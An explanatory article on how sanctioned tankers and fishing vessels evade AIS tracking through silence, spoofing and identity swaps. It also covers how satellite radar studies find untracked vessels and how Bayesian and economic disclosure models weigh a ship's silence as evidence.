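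The same ship also falsified its position. In April 2023 its AIS signal stopped in the East China Sea and reappeared ten days later off southern China. Satellite images showed that the ship had stayed where the signal stopped, preparing to deliver sanctioned oil. Ordinary gap detection would have flagged the ten days of silence, but without the images, the ship would have appeared to have sailed to southern China during the gap.

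The i Paper, a British newspaper, reported in September 2026 that tankers near the British Isles had swapped identities with much smaller vessels. A sanctioned tanker meets another vessel, sometimes a fishing boat, and after they part, each appears on tracking maps as the other. They may meet again later and swap back. NDTV's *How Putin's Shadow Fleet Is Using Fake Identities To Evade UK Seizures*, which relays the newspaper's report, names no pair of ships and gives no count, so it is some evidence that swaps happen but doesn't show how common they are.

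When two vessels exchange identities, both report their true positions, and their tracks show no gaps, impossible speeds or duplicate numbers. The sign of an exchange is a mismatch between a vessel and its name. A "fishing boat" that crosses an ocean at a steady 12 knots without stopping to fish is behaving like a cargo ship. An aircraft crew or someone viewing a satellite image can easily tell a 250-metre tanker from a trawler, but someone has to decide to look. Joshua Tallis of the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, told The i Paper that the deception may be enough to pass an initial check or escape automated tracking.

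### Why evaders began to send false reports

Spoofing may have grown because officials and insurers began to ask about gaps in ships' tracks, so evaders stopped leaving them. Lloyd's List's *Advanced spoofing hides Russian oil transfers in Gulf of Oman* similarly argues that regulatory scrutiny encourages more advanced deception, and describes false tracks that look increasingly like normal sailing. Bjorn Bergman, an analyst at Global Fishing Watch and the environmental group SkyTruth, had already noticed in 2022 that false tracks were becoming more realistic than earlier ones, which sometimes formed perfect geometric shapes.

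The best evidence for this explanation comes from insurance. Some tankers carried sanctioned oil while keeping Western insurance that required them to obey the sanctions. Samir Madani, co-founder of TankerTrackers.com, told the New York Times, as quoted by FlowingData, that they spoofed their positions to keep that insurance while carrying about $1 billion of oil. Switching off for a long time near a Russian port could prompt an insurer to ask questions, whereas a believable track somewhere else would seem to account for the ship's whereabouts.

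However, evaders still go silent as well as sending false reports. In one transfer in the Gulf of Oman, the tanker Prisma broadcast a false position off Duqm, in southern Oman, while its partner, the Rozmarine, switched off its AIS, according to Maritime Optima's *Russian Spoofing in the Gulf of Oman has Become More Advanced*. The New Konk used silence, a false position and borrowed names. Spoofing did not begin with Russia's traders, since the Kapitan Schemilkin used techniques that Venezuela and Iran had pioneered. Evaders seem to choose whichever methods suit the voyage.

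Counts of spoofing can rise without individual ships spoofing more often. Lloyd's List Intelligence's *The Secret Lives of the Shadow Fleet* recorded a significant increase in 2025 but attributes it partly to the growth of the fleet. The Atlantic Council cites a report that the fleet was adding 30 ships a month in August 2025. At that rate, BRS's figure of 1,140 tankers would grow by nearly a third in a year, and false tracks would increase by about as much even if each ship spoofed as often as before. Better detection would raise the count further.

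The waters around Scotland and Ireland present the same difficulty. British forces boarded the sanctioned tanker Smyrtos in the English Channel on 14 June 2026, and other tankers began taking the longer route to the north and west. Gonzalo Saiz Erausquin, a sanctions expert at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, says in RUSI's *The imitation game* (2026) that AIS manipulation has increased in these waters too. But The Irish Times' *Exponential environmental risks* (2026) reports that shadow fleet activity in Ireland's exclusive economic zone rose by 193% in a year. Nearly three times as much traffic would produce nearly three times as many manipulated tracks even if no ship became more deceptive. If individual ships did become more deceptive, they were probably responding to the risk of boarding rather than to questions about AIS gaps.

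In the Black Sea, drones are the more likely explanation. Ukraine attacked the tankers Virat and Kairos off the Turkish coast in late November 2025. By December, at least two tankers appeared to be following the coasts of Georgia and Turkey instead of crossing the open sea, which added about 350 miles, or 70%, to the voyage. Insurance Journal's *Russian Oil Tankers Cleave to Turkish Coast to Cut Drone Risks* (2025) warned that these tracks might also be false. In late September 2026, Ukraine claimed to have hit more than 300 Russian vessels in 11 weeks. Some of the tankers in the Financial Times report had fitted nets and metal structures against drones, so their owners expected attacks. Bridget Diakun, research director at Lloyd's List Intelligence, called the double positions new behaviour for sanctioned tankers in the region.

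Turkey requires tankers to broadcast their positions in the Bosphorus to keep the narrow waterway safe, so a tanker hiding from drones can't simply switch off its transmitter there. The rule may have encouraged ships that would otherwise have gone silent to report false positions, which may make it harder for an attacker to tell where they are or which way they are heading. But the 12 tankers are weak evidence of how evaders in general behave. If one organiser supplied the same device to all of them, they reflect a single decision.

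Their flags also suggest that they had little interest in hiding from sanctions officials. Most of the 12 had moved to the Russian flag within the past year, and Windward counted more than 80 ships that did so between July and September 2026. The maritime lawyer Erik Kravets explains in The Maritime Executive that the law of the sea allows a warship to board a vessel it suspects has no nationality, including one flying a false flag. A genuine Russian registration removes that ground for boarding. On 19–20 September many tankers loaded with Russian oil went through the English Channel together, which the Robert Lansing Institute's *Russian Flag as a Shield* (2026) describes as part of Moscow's response to the boardings. Some tankers near Britain were reportedly disguised as fishing boats, while others sailed openly as Russian ships.

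## Finding ships that report nothing

Analysts could check the false data that the Pirop and the New Konk sent, but a vessel that never broadcasts leaves no track. Finding it takes sensors that work without the crew's help. *A Synergic Integration of AIS Data and SAR Imagery to Monitor Fisheries* calls AIS, VMS and LRIT cooperative systems, because they rely on what vessels report about themselves, and calls radar and optical sensors non-cooperative.

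### What satellites can detect

Most large surveys use synthetic aperture radar (SAR). A satellite sends radar pulses towards the sea and records the reflections. Calm water reflects most of the pulse away from the satellite, while a metal hull reflects much of it back, so a ship appears as a bright spot on a dark background. SAR works at night and through cloud. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-1 satellites have a resolution of about 20 metres, which is enough to estimate a large ship's length but not to read its name.

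Optical satellites take ordinary pictures. Sentinel-2 has a finer resolution of 10 metres, but it needs daylight and a clear sky.

Other sensors pick up what a ship emits. Squid boats attract their catch at night with bright lamps, which some weather satellites can detect. According to *Vessel detection and classification from spaceborne optical images*, the main instrument for this, VIIRS, has a resolution of only 375 to 750 metres. It can detect lit boats but can't separate those that are close together, and it misses unlit ones.

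A crew that has switched off AIS may still use its navigation radar to avoid collisions. Satellites flying in formation receive the same radar pulse at slightly different times. Each time difference places the ship somewhere along a curve on the sea's surface, and the ship is where the curves cross. *Pairing AIS with RF* cites the work of HawkEye 360, one of the companies that locate ships by their radio emissions. This method can't find a boat that transmits nothing, and many small boats have no radar.

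### Matching a radar detection to an AIS track

A bright spot on a radar image may be a ship that was broadcasting normally. Before calling it a non-broadcasting vessel, analysts have to rule out every ship in the AIS data that could have been there. The data rarely include a ship's position at the moment the image was taken, and the closest position in time may be hours earlier or later.

In *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* (2022), Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues developed a matching method and applied it to 24 images from the Canadian satellite RADARSAT-2. The images covered two areas where longliners fish for tuna, one north of Madagascar and the other between French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands.

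The AIS data first had to be cleaned of signals from fishing gear. Longline crews often leave AIS beacons on their gear, and in these waters the beacons outnumbered the vessels several times over. If a beacon had stayed in the data, it could have been matched to the radar detection of a vessel that wasn't broadcasting, and that vessel would have been wrongly counted as broadcasting.

The researchers next predicted where each broadcasting vessel was when the satellite took the image. Suppose a longliner making 7 knots sent its last message 40 minutes before the image. At that speed on a straight course, it would be 8.6 kilometres further on, but it may have turned or slowed to set its line. The researchers therefore searched a year of AIS data, about 10 billion positions, for vessels of the same type at a similar speed, and mapped where they were after the same interval. They did this for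 each combination of six vessel types, six speeds and 36 time intervals, which gave 1,296 probability maps.

Most vessels had a position both before and after the image, so each had two maps. If the nearest position was more than 10 minutes before or after the image, the researchers multiplied the maps, which leaves only the places that both positions make likely. If it was closer in time, they averaged the maps, because the two contain almost the same information and multiplying them would count it twice.

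The score for pairing a vessel with a radar detection is the combined map's value at the detection's location, in probability per square kilometre. The computer scores every possible pair, accepts the highest-scoring one, removes that vessel and that detection from the list, and repeats.

Eventually only poor pairs remain, and the analyst needs a rule for rejecting them. Kroodsma and colleagues derive one by comparing the possible explanations of a detection. A match is the best explanation if

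*p*ᵥ*p*_d > *d p*_d + *f*

where *p*ᵥ is the score, *p*_d is the chance that radar detects the vessel, *d* is the density of non-broadcasting vessels and *f* is the density of false detections. The right-hand side is roughly the number of unmatched detections per square kilometre, which was about 0.000027 north of Madagascar, or one in 37,000 square kilometres. A score of 0.001 easily passes this test. With a score of 0.000001, the detection is much more likely to be some other vessel.

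The rule is partly circular because it requires the density of non-broadcasting vessels, which the researchers wanted to estimate. However, two analysts who judged the pairs by eye arrived at a similar threshold, and few pairs scored near it, so the exact threshold has little effect on the result.

The method worked far better than projecting each vessel's position in a straight line from its course and speed. *DarkVesselNet* warns that simple interpolation may be especially misleading for suspicious vessels. It also advises against calling an unmatched detection a dark vessel unless the matching rules are documented.

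### Counting the vessels left over

Radar detected 493 vessels, 102 of which had no AIS match. But radar misses some vessels, especially small ones. It detected over 90% of 60-metre broadcasting vessels and only about 20% of 20-metre ones. If the same rates apply to silent vessels, each unmatched 20-metre vessel represents about five silent vessels of that length. Kroodsma and colleagues used the relationship between length and detection rate to estimate how many vessels both radar and AIS had missed, allowing for errors in the lengths measured from the images.

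| | North of Madagascar | Near French Polynesia and the Line Islands |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 15 | 9 |
| Period | October 2019 – January 2020 | August – September 2019 |
| Radar detections | 320 | 173 |
| Detections without an AIS match | 88 | 14 |
| Estimated non-broadcasting vessels | 172 ± 30 | 19 ± 3 |
| Estimated share of fishing vessels not broadcasting | 32–40% | 10–12% |

About half of the estimated non-broadcasting vessels north of Madagascar come from the correction. The researchers tested the correction on broadcasting vessels, whose true number they knew, and found an average error of 9%. That test can't show whether non-broadcasting vessels reflect radar as well as broadcasting ones. If more of them have wooden or fibreglass hulls, which reflect radar weakly, the true number is higher than the estimate.

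The estimates also count a ship again each time it appears in an image. Many vessels appeared in more than one, and 203 broadcasting vessels accounted for 529 appearances. Nobody can tell how many of the unmatched detections were of the same boat.

### Three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels

*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to coastal waters around the world, using radar images from 2017 to 2021 and 53 billion AIS messages. The images covered just over 15% of the ocean, but more than three-quarters of industrial activity takes place there. Radar showed an average of about 63,300 vessels at any moment, nearly half of them fishing vessels.

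Between 72% and 76% of the industrial fishing vessels were "not publicly tracked", meaning they didn't appear in publicly accessible AIS data. For other vessels, such as cargo ships and tankers, the figure was 21–30%.

To find ships, the computer compared each pixel with the sea around it and flagged those that were much brighter. The threshold was between 14 and 24 standard deviations above the local average, depending on the satellite and the period. A neural network then removed false detections and estimated each vessel's length. A car travelling at more than 100 kilometres an hour on a coastal motorway can appear over a kilometre from the road, in the water, and be mistaken for a ship. The researchers discarded detections where such traffic might appear, about 1% of the total, and estimate that at most about 2% of the rest are false.

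Paolo and colleagues had too many detections to review the pairs by eye, so they calculated how many times radar should have detected broadcasting vessels, 17 million, and chose the score threshold that produced that many matches. The total should be about right if they estimated radar's detection rate correctly, but individual matches can still be wrong, so the data are better evidence about a region than about a single ship.

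The network separated fishing vessels from others by their length and surroundings, including the depth, temperature, distance from port and usual traffic, rather than by their shape. It was right for about 90% of the vessels in the test, but the researchers knew what those vessels were only because they broadcast AIS. Paolo and colleagues expect more errors where almost nobody broadcasts, as in parts of Southeast Asia. The result also depends on the mix of vessels they assume. The network classed 63% of the roughly 30,000 untracked vessels as fishing vessels when they assumed that a third of vessels were fishing, and 77% when they assumed two-thirds. Most of the spread in the published percentages comes from this assumption.

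Even with these uncertainties, radar shows that the world's fishing is distributed differently than AIS data alone suggest. Europe and Asia have similar amounts of fishing in the AIS data, but Asia accounts for 70% of the fishing vessels that radar detected. In the Mediterranean, AIS shows more than ten times as much fishing in European waters as in African ones, but radar detected similar numbers of vessels in both.

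Global Fishing Watch has since added Sentinel-2 images, which it says have tripled its detection capacity and help most near the coast. The organisation's *In landmark year for ocean transparency* (2026) reports 45 million vessel detections across 291 million square kilometres, about 80% of the world's ocean. A single boat can account for many of these detections. Global Fishing Watch also claims to map 100% of the industrial fishing fleet, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that satellites miss small boats.

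### The fleet in North Korean waters

Some untracked fleets fish illegally. In *Illuminating dark fishing fleets in North Korea*, Park and colleagues (2020) combined AIS, radar, optical images and night lights to study the waters between the Koreas, Japan and Russia. They found that more than 900 vessels of Chinese origin fished illegally in North Korean waters in 2017, and more than 700 in 2018. Over the two years, these vessels caught an estimated total of more than 164,000 tonnes of squid worth over $440 million, about as much as Japan and South Korea caught together. About 3,000 small North Korean boats also fished in Russian waters, mostly illegally.

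The sensors made up for one another's weaknesses. Radar finds large vessels through cloud, night lights pick out squid boats, and sharp optical images help identify the type of vessel. Satellite images alone couldn't establish that the fishing was illegal, but United Nations sanctions adopted in 2017 forbid North Korea to sell fishing rights, so an unpublished access agreement couldn't have made it legal.

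Paolo and colleagues later found even more fishing on the western side of the Korean Peninsula, where radar showed about 40 vessels per 1,000 square kilometres, the highest density in the world from 2017 to 2019. The number of vessels peaked every May, when China bans fishing in its own waters, and fell by 85% when North Korea closed its borders during the pandemic. This timing suggests that many of the boats were Chinese, although a radar image doesn't show a vessel's flag.

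### Fishing in protected areas

Two studies published in *Science* in July 2025 used radar to look for industrial fishing in marine protected areas, and their results seem to conflict. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues, 2025) detected such fishing in 47% of coastal protected areas between 2022 and 2024. *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas* (Raynor, Orofino and colleagues, 2025) found an average of one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometres at the time of a satellite pass, a ninth of the density in unprotected national waters.

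The two studies' results differ mainly because they covered different places. Beckwith explains in *Two studies reveal global patterns of industrial fishing across marine protected areas* that Seguin and colleagues included 6,021 areas with many levels of protection, while Raynor and colleagues analysed 455 that ban industrial fishing completely. Many protected areas allow industrial fishing, so a trawler in one of them may be fishing legally. Seguin and Mouillot report in *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored* that 80% of marine protected areas in the European Union don't prohibit industrial activities.

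In Seguin and colleagues' data, 67% of the fishing vessels detected in protected areas were untracked, about the same share as outside those areas. The share was 80% in the category of protected areas with the strictest aims. UC Santa Barbara's *Satellites show that strictly protected marine areas exclude industrial fishing* reports that AIS missed almost 90% of the vessels that radar detected in the areas Raynor and colleagues studied.

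A high share of untracked boats in these places doesn't prove that crews switch off AIS to poach, because the share can rise even if nobody switches it off. Suppose 67 of 100 boats in an area are untracked. If a fishing ban then keeps out half of the 33 tracked boats and none of the others, the untracked share rises to 80%. The untracked boats may well be breaking the ban, but they could be boats that never had AIS. False detections also make up a larger share of the total where there are few real vessels.

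Empty images also don't prove that a ban works. UC Santa Barbara reports that the share of protected areas with no detected vessels rose from 25% to 42% when the sample was expanded to 638 by adding areas imaged less often. It describes this as further evidence that there is little fishing, but satellites had fewer chances to detect a boat in the added areas. Governments may also have put protected areas where few boats fished before the ban. Seguin and colleagues found that an area's size and remoteness predicted fishing better than its management category, and Raynor's team leaves open what caused the low numbers.

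A vessel in a radar image may also be passing through rather than fishing. Seguin and Mouillot compared detections in each protected area with the hours of fishing estimated from AIS and found that the two were highly correlated. Detections are therefore a reasonable guide to how much fishing an area has, but they don't show that a particular boat was fishing when the satellite passed.

### Untracked does not mean illegal

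The longliners north of Madagascar show how a large fleet can go untracked without breaking any AIS rule. Vessels from Taiwan and the Seychelles did about 90% of the AIS-recorded fishing there. When Kroodsma and colleagues compared AIS data with the register of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission, 38% of Taiwan's registered vessels and 39% of the Seychelles' were missing from the AIS data. These missing vessels could account for all the unmatched detections. The researchers knew of no rule that required Seychelles vessels to carry AIS, and Taiwan's requirement for vessels over 20 tons dates from January 2022, two years after the last image. A longliner there could have been authorised to fish and had no duty to broadcast, while reporting its position privately by VMS.

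Some untracked ships may have been broadcasting AIS signals. Most of the untracked cargo ships and other non-fishing vessels that Paolo and colleagues found in Asia were in waters where satellites receive AIS poorly, so the satellites may have missed signals from many of them. Some governments also restrict the data from shore receivers. A ship that spoofs its position can also produce an unmatched detection, as the Kapitan Schemilkin could have done while its AIS showed it circling off Greece.

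Even where reception is good and many boats must carry AIS, some ships are missing from the data. *Maritime Activities Observed Through Open-Access Positioning Data* uses Paolo and colleagues' map to estimate that 21% of vessels in the Baltic and the neighbouring Skagerrak are untracked. The possible reasons it lists include vessels not being required to carry AIS and crews forgetting to switch it on.

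An analyst usually needs to know a ship's type, flag and size to establish that it should have been broadcasting. The SOLAS thresholds are in gross tonnage, a measure of volume, while radar gives only a rough length. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) proposes estimating tonnage from the image before searching for an AIS match. It notes that existing collections of radar images lack the tonnage data needed to train such a system directly.

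Nobody knows how much untracked fishing is illegal. In TodayHeadline's *Satellite mapping and AI expose widespread off-radar fishing*, a copy of a Financial Times article, Kroodsma estimates that up to 20% of all fishing may be illegal or unregulated, but adds that the data are too poor to know. If 75% of fishing is untracked, that 20% would make up only about 27% of untracked fishing, even if all of it were untracked.

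Known offenders often do not broadcast AIS. Kroodsma and colleagues report that only a handful of the few hundred vessels on the IUU fishing list broadcast in 2020 and 2021, although some of the others may no longer have been at sea. Of about 200 vessels with reported cases of forced labour, around a quarter broadcast AIS. That is close to the share of all industrial fishing vessels that Paolo and colleagues could match to AIS broadcasts, so the absence of AIS does little to distinguish these vessels from the rest.

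### What satellites still miss

Satellite surveys work best for large vessels, which are a small part of the world's fishing fleet. *Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets* cites estimates of about 3.5 million vessels. Only 64,000 of them are longer than 24 metres, though these take a disproportionate share of the catch. Paolo and colleagues detected about 80% of vessels between 25 and 50 metres, but the rate fell steeply for smaller ones. Rough seas and nearby larger vessels hide small boats. The researchers also excluded everything within a kilometre of shore, where rocks and uncertain coastlines cause errors. Since the small boats that surveys tend to miss are also less likely to carry AIS, the true share of untracked vessels is probably higher than the researchers estimated.

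Satellites also pass too rarely to catch most short visits. A pair of Sentinel-1 satellites images the same coastal waters about every six days. If a 30-metre boat spends 24 hours in a closed area, there is about a one in six chance that a satellite passes during that time. With an 80% detection rate, the chance of finding the boat is about 13%. A boat that made the trip every week would be detected about seven times a year. That is enough to show that someone fishes there, but the images would not show that all seven detections were the same boat.

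Sentinel-1 doesn't cover most of the open ocean, and a single medium-resolution satellite radar image covers less than 0.1% of the world's sea. Images from other satellites can be expensive, so it matters which areas they cover. Kroodsma and colleagues calculate that about 70 well-placed RADARSAT-2 images a week could cover half of the world's longline fishing. They chose the locations from AIS data, assuming that silent vessels fish where broadcasting vessels do. That assumption held in their two study areas, but the survey would miss a fleet that deliberately went elsewhere.

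Authorities also need to identify a vessel before they can act against it. Grist's *The ocean is awash in data. The challenge is seeing what matters* describes how Global Fishing Watch and the research institute Ai2 used tracking data and satellite analysis to find 14 longliners in Panama's Cordillera de Coiba, a protected area where fishing was prohibited. The January 2025 information helped authorities build cases against several vessels and led to the largest seizure for illegal fishing in the country's protected areas. An official at Panama's environment ministry says vessel activity there has fallen substantially since.

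## When silence is evidence

Officials often know only that a vessel stopped reporting, and have to decide how strong that is as evidence. Logic textbooks call drawing a conclusion from a lack of information the argument from ignorance, and usually class it as a fallacy. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that some versions of it are legitimate and that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. If so, a ship's silence can be anything from strong evidence to almost none, depending on where the ship is.

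### The argument and its premises

Applied to a ship, the argument from silence runs as follows:

1. The crew could have reported the ship's position.
2. Reporting would have cost them little.
3. Someone would have received the report.
4. An innocent crew would have wanted to report.
5. So a silent crew is probably hiding something.

Many crews can't report because they have no AIS transmitter. Welch and colleagues cite an estimate that vessels with AIS do 50–80% of the fishing more than 100 nautical miles from shore, which leaves 20–50% to vessels without it. Silence is therefore stronger evidence when a vessel had been reporting, since its crew evidently had a working transmitter. Transmitters do break down, but the Oyang 77's is unlikely to have failed and recovered nine times next to the same boundary through a fault.

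AIS reports take little money or effort to send because they are automatic, but broadcasting a position can be risky, depending on who else can read it. A broadcast may endanger a tuna boat near Somali pirates or a tanker in the Strait of Hormuz, and a trawler off Alaska may lose a good fishing ground to rivals. Some governments exempt fishing vessels from AIS because they consider fishing locations confidential. VMS reports are private, so a skipper who fears only pirates or rivals has no reason to stop sending them. Silence on VMS is therefore stronger evidence than silence on AIS, unless the crew also fears a government that receives the data.

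A ship whose crew reports on schedule can still seem silent where reception is poor, as in Tokyo Bay. Analysts can mostly account for this by checking how well receivers were picking up the ship and its neighbours, but the check fails if the neighbours have all switched off their transmitters too.

The weakest premise is probably that an innocent crew would want to report its position. The crew whose gear beacon revealed an authorised transfer of catch could have made the transfer openly without breaking a rule, but nobody offered them anything for it. Reporting helps prevent collisions, but that matters little on an empty ocean.

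This premise becomes much stronger once somebody asks. If an owner knows that officials suspect the ship and has a VMS record or logbook that would clear it, the owner has a strong reason to produce that evidence. A refusal is therefore stronger evidence than the original gap in the AIS data.

If all four premises hold, it still follows only that the crew is hiding something, which could be a fishing ground, a poor safety record or a crime other than the one under investigation. Even a secret trip across a boundary may be legal under an unpublished access agreement.

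### Bayes' rule in odds form

Each of these objections describes a way an innocent ship can fall silent. To weigh silence as evidence, an analyst needs to know how often innocent ships and guilty ships each fall silent. Bayes' rule combines those two rates with the base rate, the share of all ships that are guilty.

Let *D* mean that the crew switched off deliberately and *E* be the evidence, such as a gap that a detection rule has flagged. There are two ways to write the probability that both are true:

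P(*D* and *E*) = P(*D* given *E*) × P(*E*) = P(*E* given *D*) × P(*D*)

The same holds for "not *D*", meaning that the gap had some other cause. Dividing the equation for *D* by the one for not *D* cancels P(*E*) and leaves

P(*D* given *E*) / P(not *D* given *E*) = [P(*D*) / P(not *D*)] × [P(*E* given *D*) / P(*E* given not *D*)]

The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the evidence if the suspicion is true, divided by its probability if the suspicion is false. Odds of 1 to 4 equal a probability of 20%.

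A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Milgrom (1981) calls such evidence neutral in *Good News and Bad News*, an economics article on how people interpret information from interested parties. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds, and silence can have this effect too.

In the Strait of Hormuz, silence was evidence against a link to Iran, if Lloyd's List Intelligence's preliminary figures for 20–26 July 2026 are right. About 70% of that week's 39 crossings were dark, including 21 of the 22 by ships without Iranian links. That leaves only about six dark crossings among the 17 by Iran-linked ships. The chance of silence was therefore about 35% for an Iran-linked ship and 95% for any other, a likelihood ratio of 0.37. Iran-linked ships made 44% of all crossings but only about 22% of the dark ones, so an official who treated silence as a sign of sanctions evasion would have been wrong.

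### What a flagged gap is worth

Welch and colleagues used a rule to identify deliberate switch-offs. It flags about 47% of them and 3.72% of gaps with other causes, so the likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.47/0.0372, or about 13.

In the test, 86% of the flagged gaps were deliberate, but that share depends on the base rate as well as the rule. The three figures imply that about a third of all gaps in the test set were deliberate, since odds of 1 to 2, multiplied by 13, give roughly 6 to 1, or 86%.

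Where only 2% of gaps are deliberate, a gap flagged by the same rule is much less likely to be deliberate. Out of 10,000 gaps, 200 are deliberate, and the rule flags about 95 of them. It also flags about 365 of the 9,800 gaps with other causes, so only 95 of the 460 flagged gaps, or about 21%, are deliberate.

| Share of all gaps that are deliberate | Chance that a flagged gap is deliberate | Chance that an unflagged gap is deliberate |
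|---|---|---|
| 2% | 21% | 1% |
| 10% | 59% | 6% |
| One third | 86% | 21% |
| 50% | 93% | 35% |

A flagged gap in the first row is no more likely to be deliberate than an unflagged gap in the third. An analyst judging either one has to know something about the fleet and the waters it came from. The chance that a flagged gap is deliberate exceeds 50% only if more than about 7% of all gaps, flagged or not, are deliberate.

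Nobody has measured the base rate for the world's oceans. If it were 10% among the gaps that Welch and colleagues classified, about 23,000 of their 55,368 suspected events would have innocent causes, rather than the nearly 8,000 implied by the test set. The hot spots could still be in the right places, because a surplus of deliberate gaps would stand out from the false alarms, but conclusions about individual vessels would need much more caution.

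The share of gaps that the rule flags gives a rough estimate of the base rate. If that share is *f*, the estimate is (*f* − 0.037)/(0.473 − 0.037). If the rule flags 18% of the gaps in an area, the estimated base rate is about a third, and if it flags 4.6%, the estimate is about 2%. Low estimates are very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If the true rate in those waters were 4.5% rather than 3.7%, a flagged share of 4.6% would imply that hardly any of the gaps were deliberate.

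Odds also make it easy to add a second clue. Suppose a signal is three times as likely to return in mid-ocean after a deliberate switch-off as after a breakdown. For a flagged gap where the base rate is 2%, multiplying the odds by three would raise the chance of disabling from 21% to 44%. This works only if the two clues are independent once the cause is known. Ten gaps from one boat, for example, are not independent if one loose cable could explain them all.

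### From deliberate to illegal

A flag is evidence that a crew deliberately switched off its transponder, but authorities usually want to know whether the crew broke the law. To estimate that, they need the share of deliberate switch-offs that hide illegal fishing, which nobody knows. We will assume the share is 30%.

Boats whose transmitters failed can fish illegally too, so the calculation also needs a rate of illegal fishing for them. Welch and colleagues cite an estimate that one in five wild-caught fish is illegal or unreported. The calculation uses 20% as a rough second assumption, although the estimate is a share of fish rather than trips. The last assumption is that the rule flags deliberate switch-offs equally often whether or not they hide a crime.

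On these assumptions, if a third of gaps are deliberate, 23% of all boats with gaps are fishing illegally, as are 29% of boats with flagged gaps. The flag has a likelihood ratio of only 1.3 for illegal fishing, compared with 13 for deliberate disabling. If 2% of gaps are deliberate, the flag raises the chance of illegal fishing from 20% to 22%.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 30%. If 60% of deliberate switch-offs hid illegal fishing, a flag would raise the chance of illegal fishing from 33% to 55%. The right figure surely varies by place, and is probably higher along Argentina's boundary than off Alaska. An investigator would therefore learn more from finding out what a fleet usually hides when it goes silent than from a more accurate detector of switch-offs.

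Weak evidence still has uses. Under the original assumptions, inspectors would find about 23 offenders if they checked 100 random boats with gaps, and about 29 if they checked 100 with flagged gaps. Welch and colleagues suggest using their models to position patrols and to choose which vessels to inspect in port. NOAA Fisheries describes the research as another tool for law enforcement, and adds that it shows the limits of relying too much on AIS. A 29% chance can justify an inspection, which delays an innocent crew by a few hours, but it would be a very poor basis for a fine.

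### Why an honest seller tells everything

Crews can anticipate how others will interpret their silence, but the analysis so far has treated their behaviour as fixed. Economists have studied the same problem in markets where a seller knows more than the buyer and chooses what to reveal.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) describes a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. If the label is blank, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three". If the label reads "at least six", the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. Buyers assume the lowest number consistent with the label, so the seller does best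 to print the true number.

This works even if there is only one seller, so the buyer doesn't need an honest competitor for comparison. But it requires that the seller can't lie. Grossman justifies this by assuming that buyers can check any statement afterwards at no cost. The seller can then guarantee each statement, and buyers would ignore any that lacked a guarantee.

Milgrom reached the same result in a model where a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may withhold any of them but not falsify them. The buyer then decides how much to buy. In equilibrium, when each side responds as well as it can to the other, the buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and the salesman reveals everything relevant.

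The salesman can always reveal all the data, so he will choose a vaguer report only if the buyer will think at least as well of the product as he would with the full data. The buyer's estimate is therefore never too low. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, so his estimate can't be too high in some cases without being too low in others. It must be correct in every case, which means the salesman has hidden nothing that would change it.

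Grossman and Milgrom don't have to assume that an innocent party would want to report. The buyer's suspicion gives every seller whose product is better than the worst a reason to disclose its quality. Something similar could happen at sea if insurers or port officials assumed the worst about every unexplained silence. Honest crews would then have a new reason to report, provided that reporting could clear them and wasn't too burdensome.

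Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to review only some of the data. The salesman shows the most favourable pieces and withholds the rest, and the buyer assumes that the missing pieces are no better than the worst one shown. An official who can review only five of a tanker's 50 voyages would face the same problem if the owner chose the five, but could stop the owner from selecting the best by choosing them personally.

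### Hiding among those with nothing to disclose

Milgrom acknowledges that his model takes an extreme view of what a buyer can verify. In the model, the buyer can check each piece of data and also the claim "I have reported everything I know". At sea, that would mean knowing whether a ship's transmitter is broken or its crew is withholding its position.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers sometimes withhold information that would move their company's share price, even when releasing it would not change the company's future earnings. He set aside what he calls proprietary information, whose release could change those earnings. A skipper's knowledge of a good fishing ground is proprietary in this sense, and keeping it secret is easy to explain, because rivals would come and take the fish.

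One answer is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager is withholding bad news or has no news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this idea and found that disclosure is then only partial, with managers announcing good news and withholding bad news.

Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012), in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*, set out the mathematics. A manager learns the company's value with probability *q*, and investors know *q*. There is a cut-off value γ at which the manager is indifferent between speaking and staying silent. It satisfies

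(1 − *q*)(*m* − γ) = *q* × *H*(γ)

where *m* is the average value before any news and *H*(γ) is the average amount by which values fall short of γ, counting values above γ as zero.

Suppose the owners of 1,000 tankers apply for insurance, and each tanker has a recorder that stores its past positions. Each tanker's record deserves a score between 0 (the worst) and 1 (spotless), and the scores are spread evenly. The recorder has failed on 100 ships, so *q* is 0.9. The owners of the other 900 can show the record or withhold it, but can't alter it. The insurer offers better terms for a higher score and can't tell a failed recorder from a withheld record.

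At first the insurer might give silent ships the average score of 0.5. The 450 owners with working recorders and scores below 0.5 would then withhold their records. Their average is 0.25, and the 100 ships with failed recorders still average 0.5, so the average for all silent ships would be about 0.30. Once the insurer lowered the score for silence to 0.30, owners between 0.30 and 0.5 would do better to show their records, which would lower the average again. In Grossman's market this would continue to zero, but here the average stops falling at 0.24 because the ships with failed recorders keep it up.

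If scores are evenly spread, *m* = ½ and *H*(γ) = γ²/2, so the equation gives γ = *s*/(1 + *s*), where *s* = √(1 − *q*). The table shows the result for three levels of reliability.

| Recorders that work | Score the insurer gives to silence | Silent ships per 1,000 | Of these, ships withholding a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 707 | 207 (29%) |
| 90% | 0.24 | 316 | 216 (68%) |
| 99% | 0.09 | 100 | 90 (90%) |

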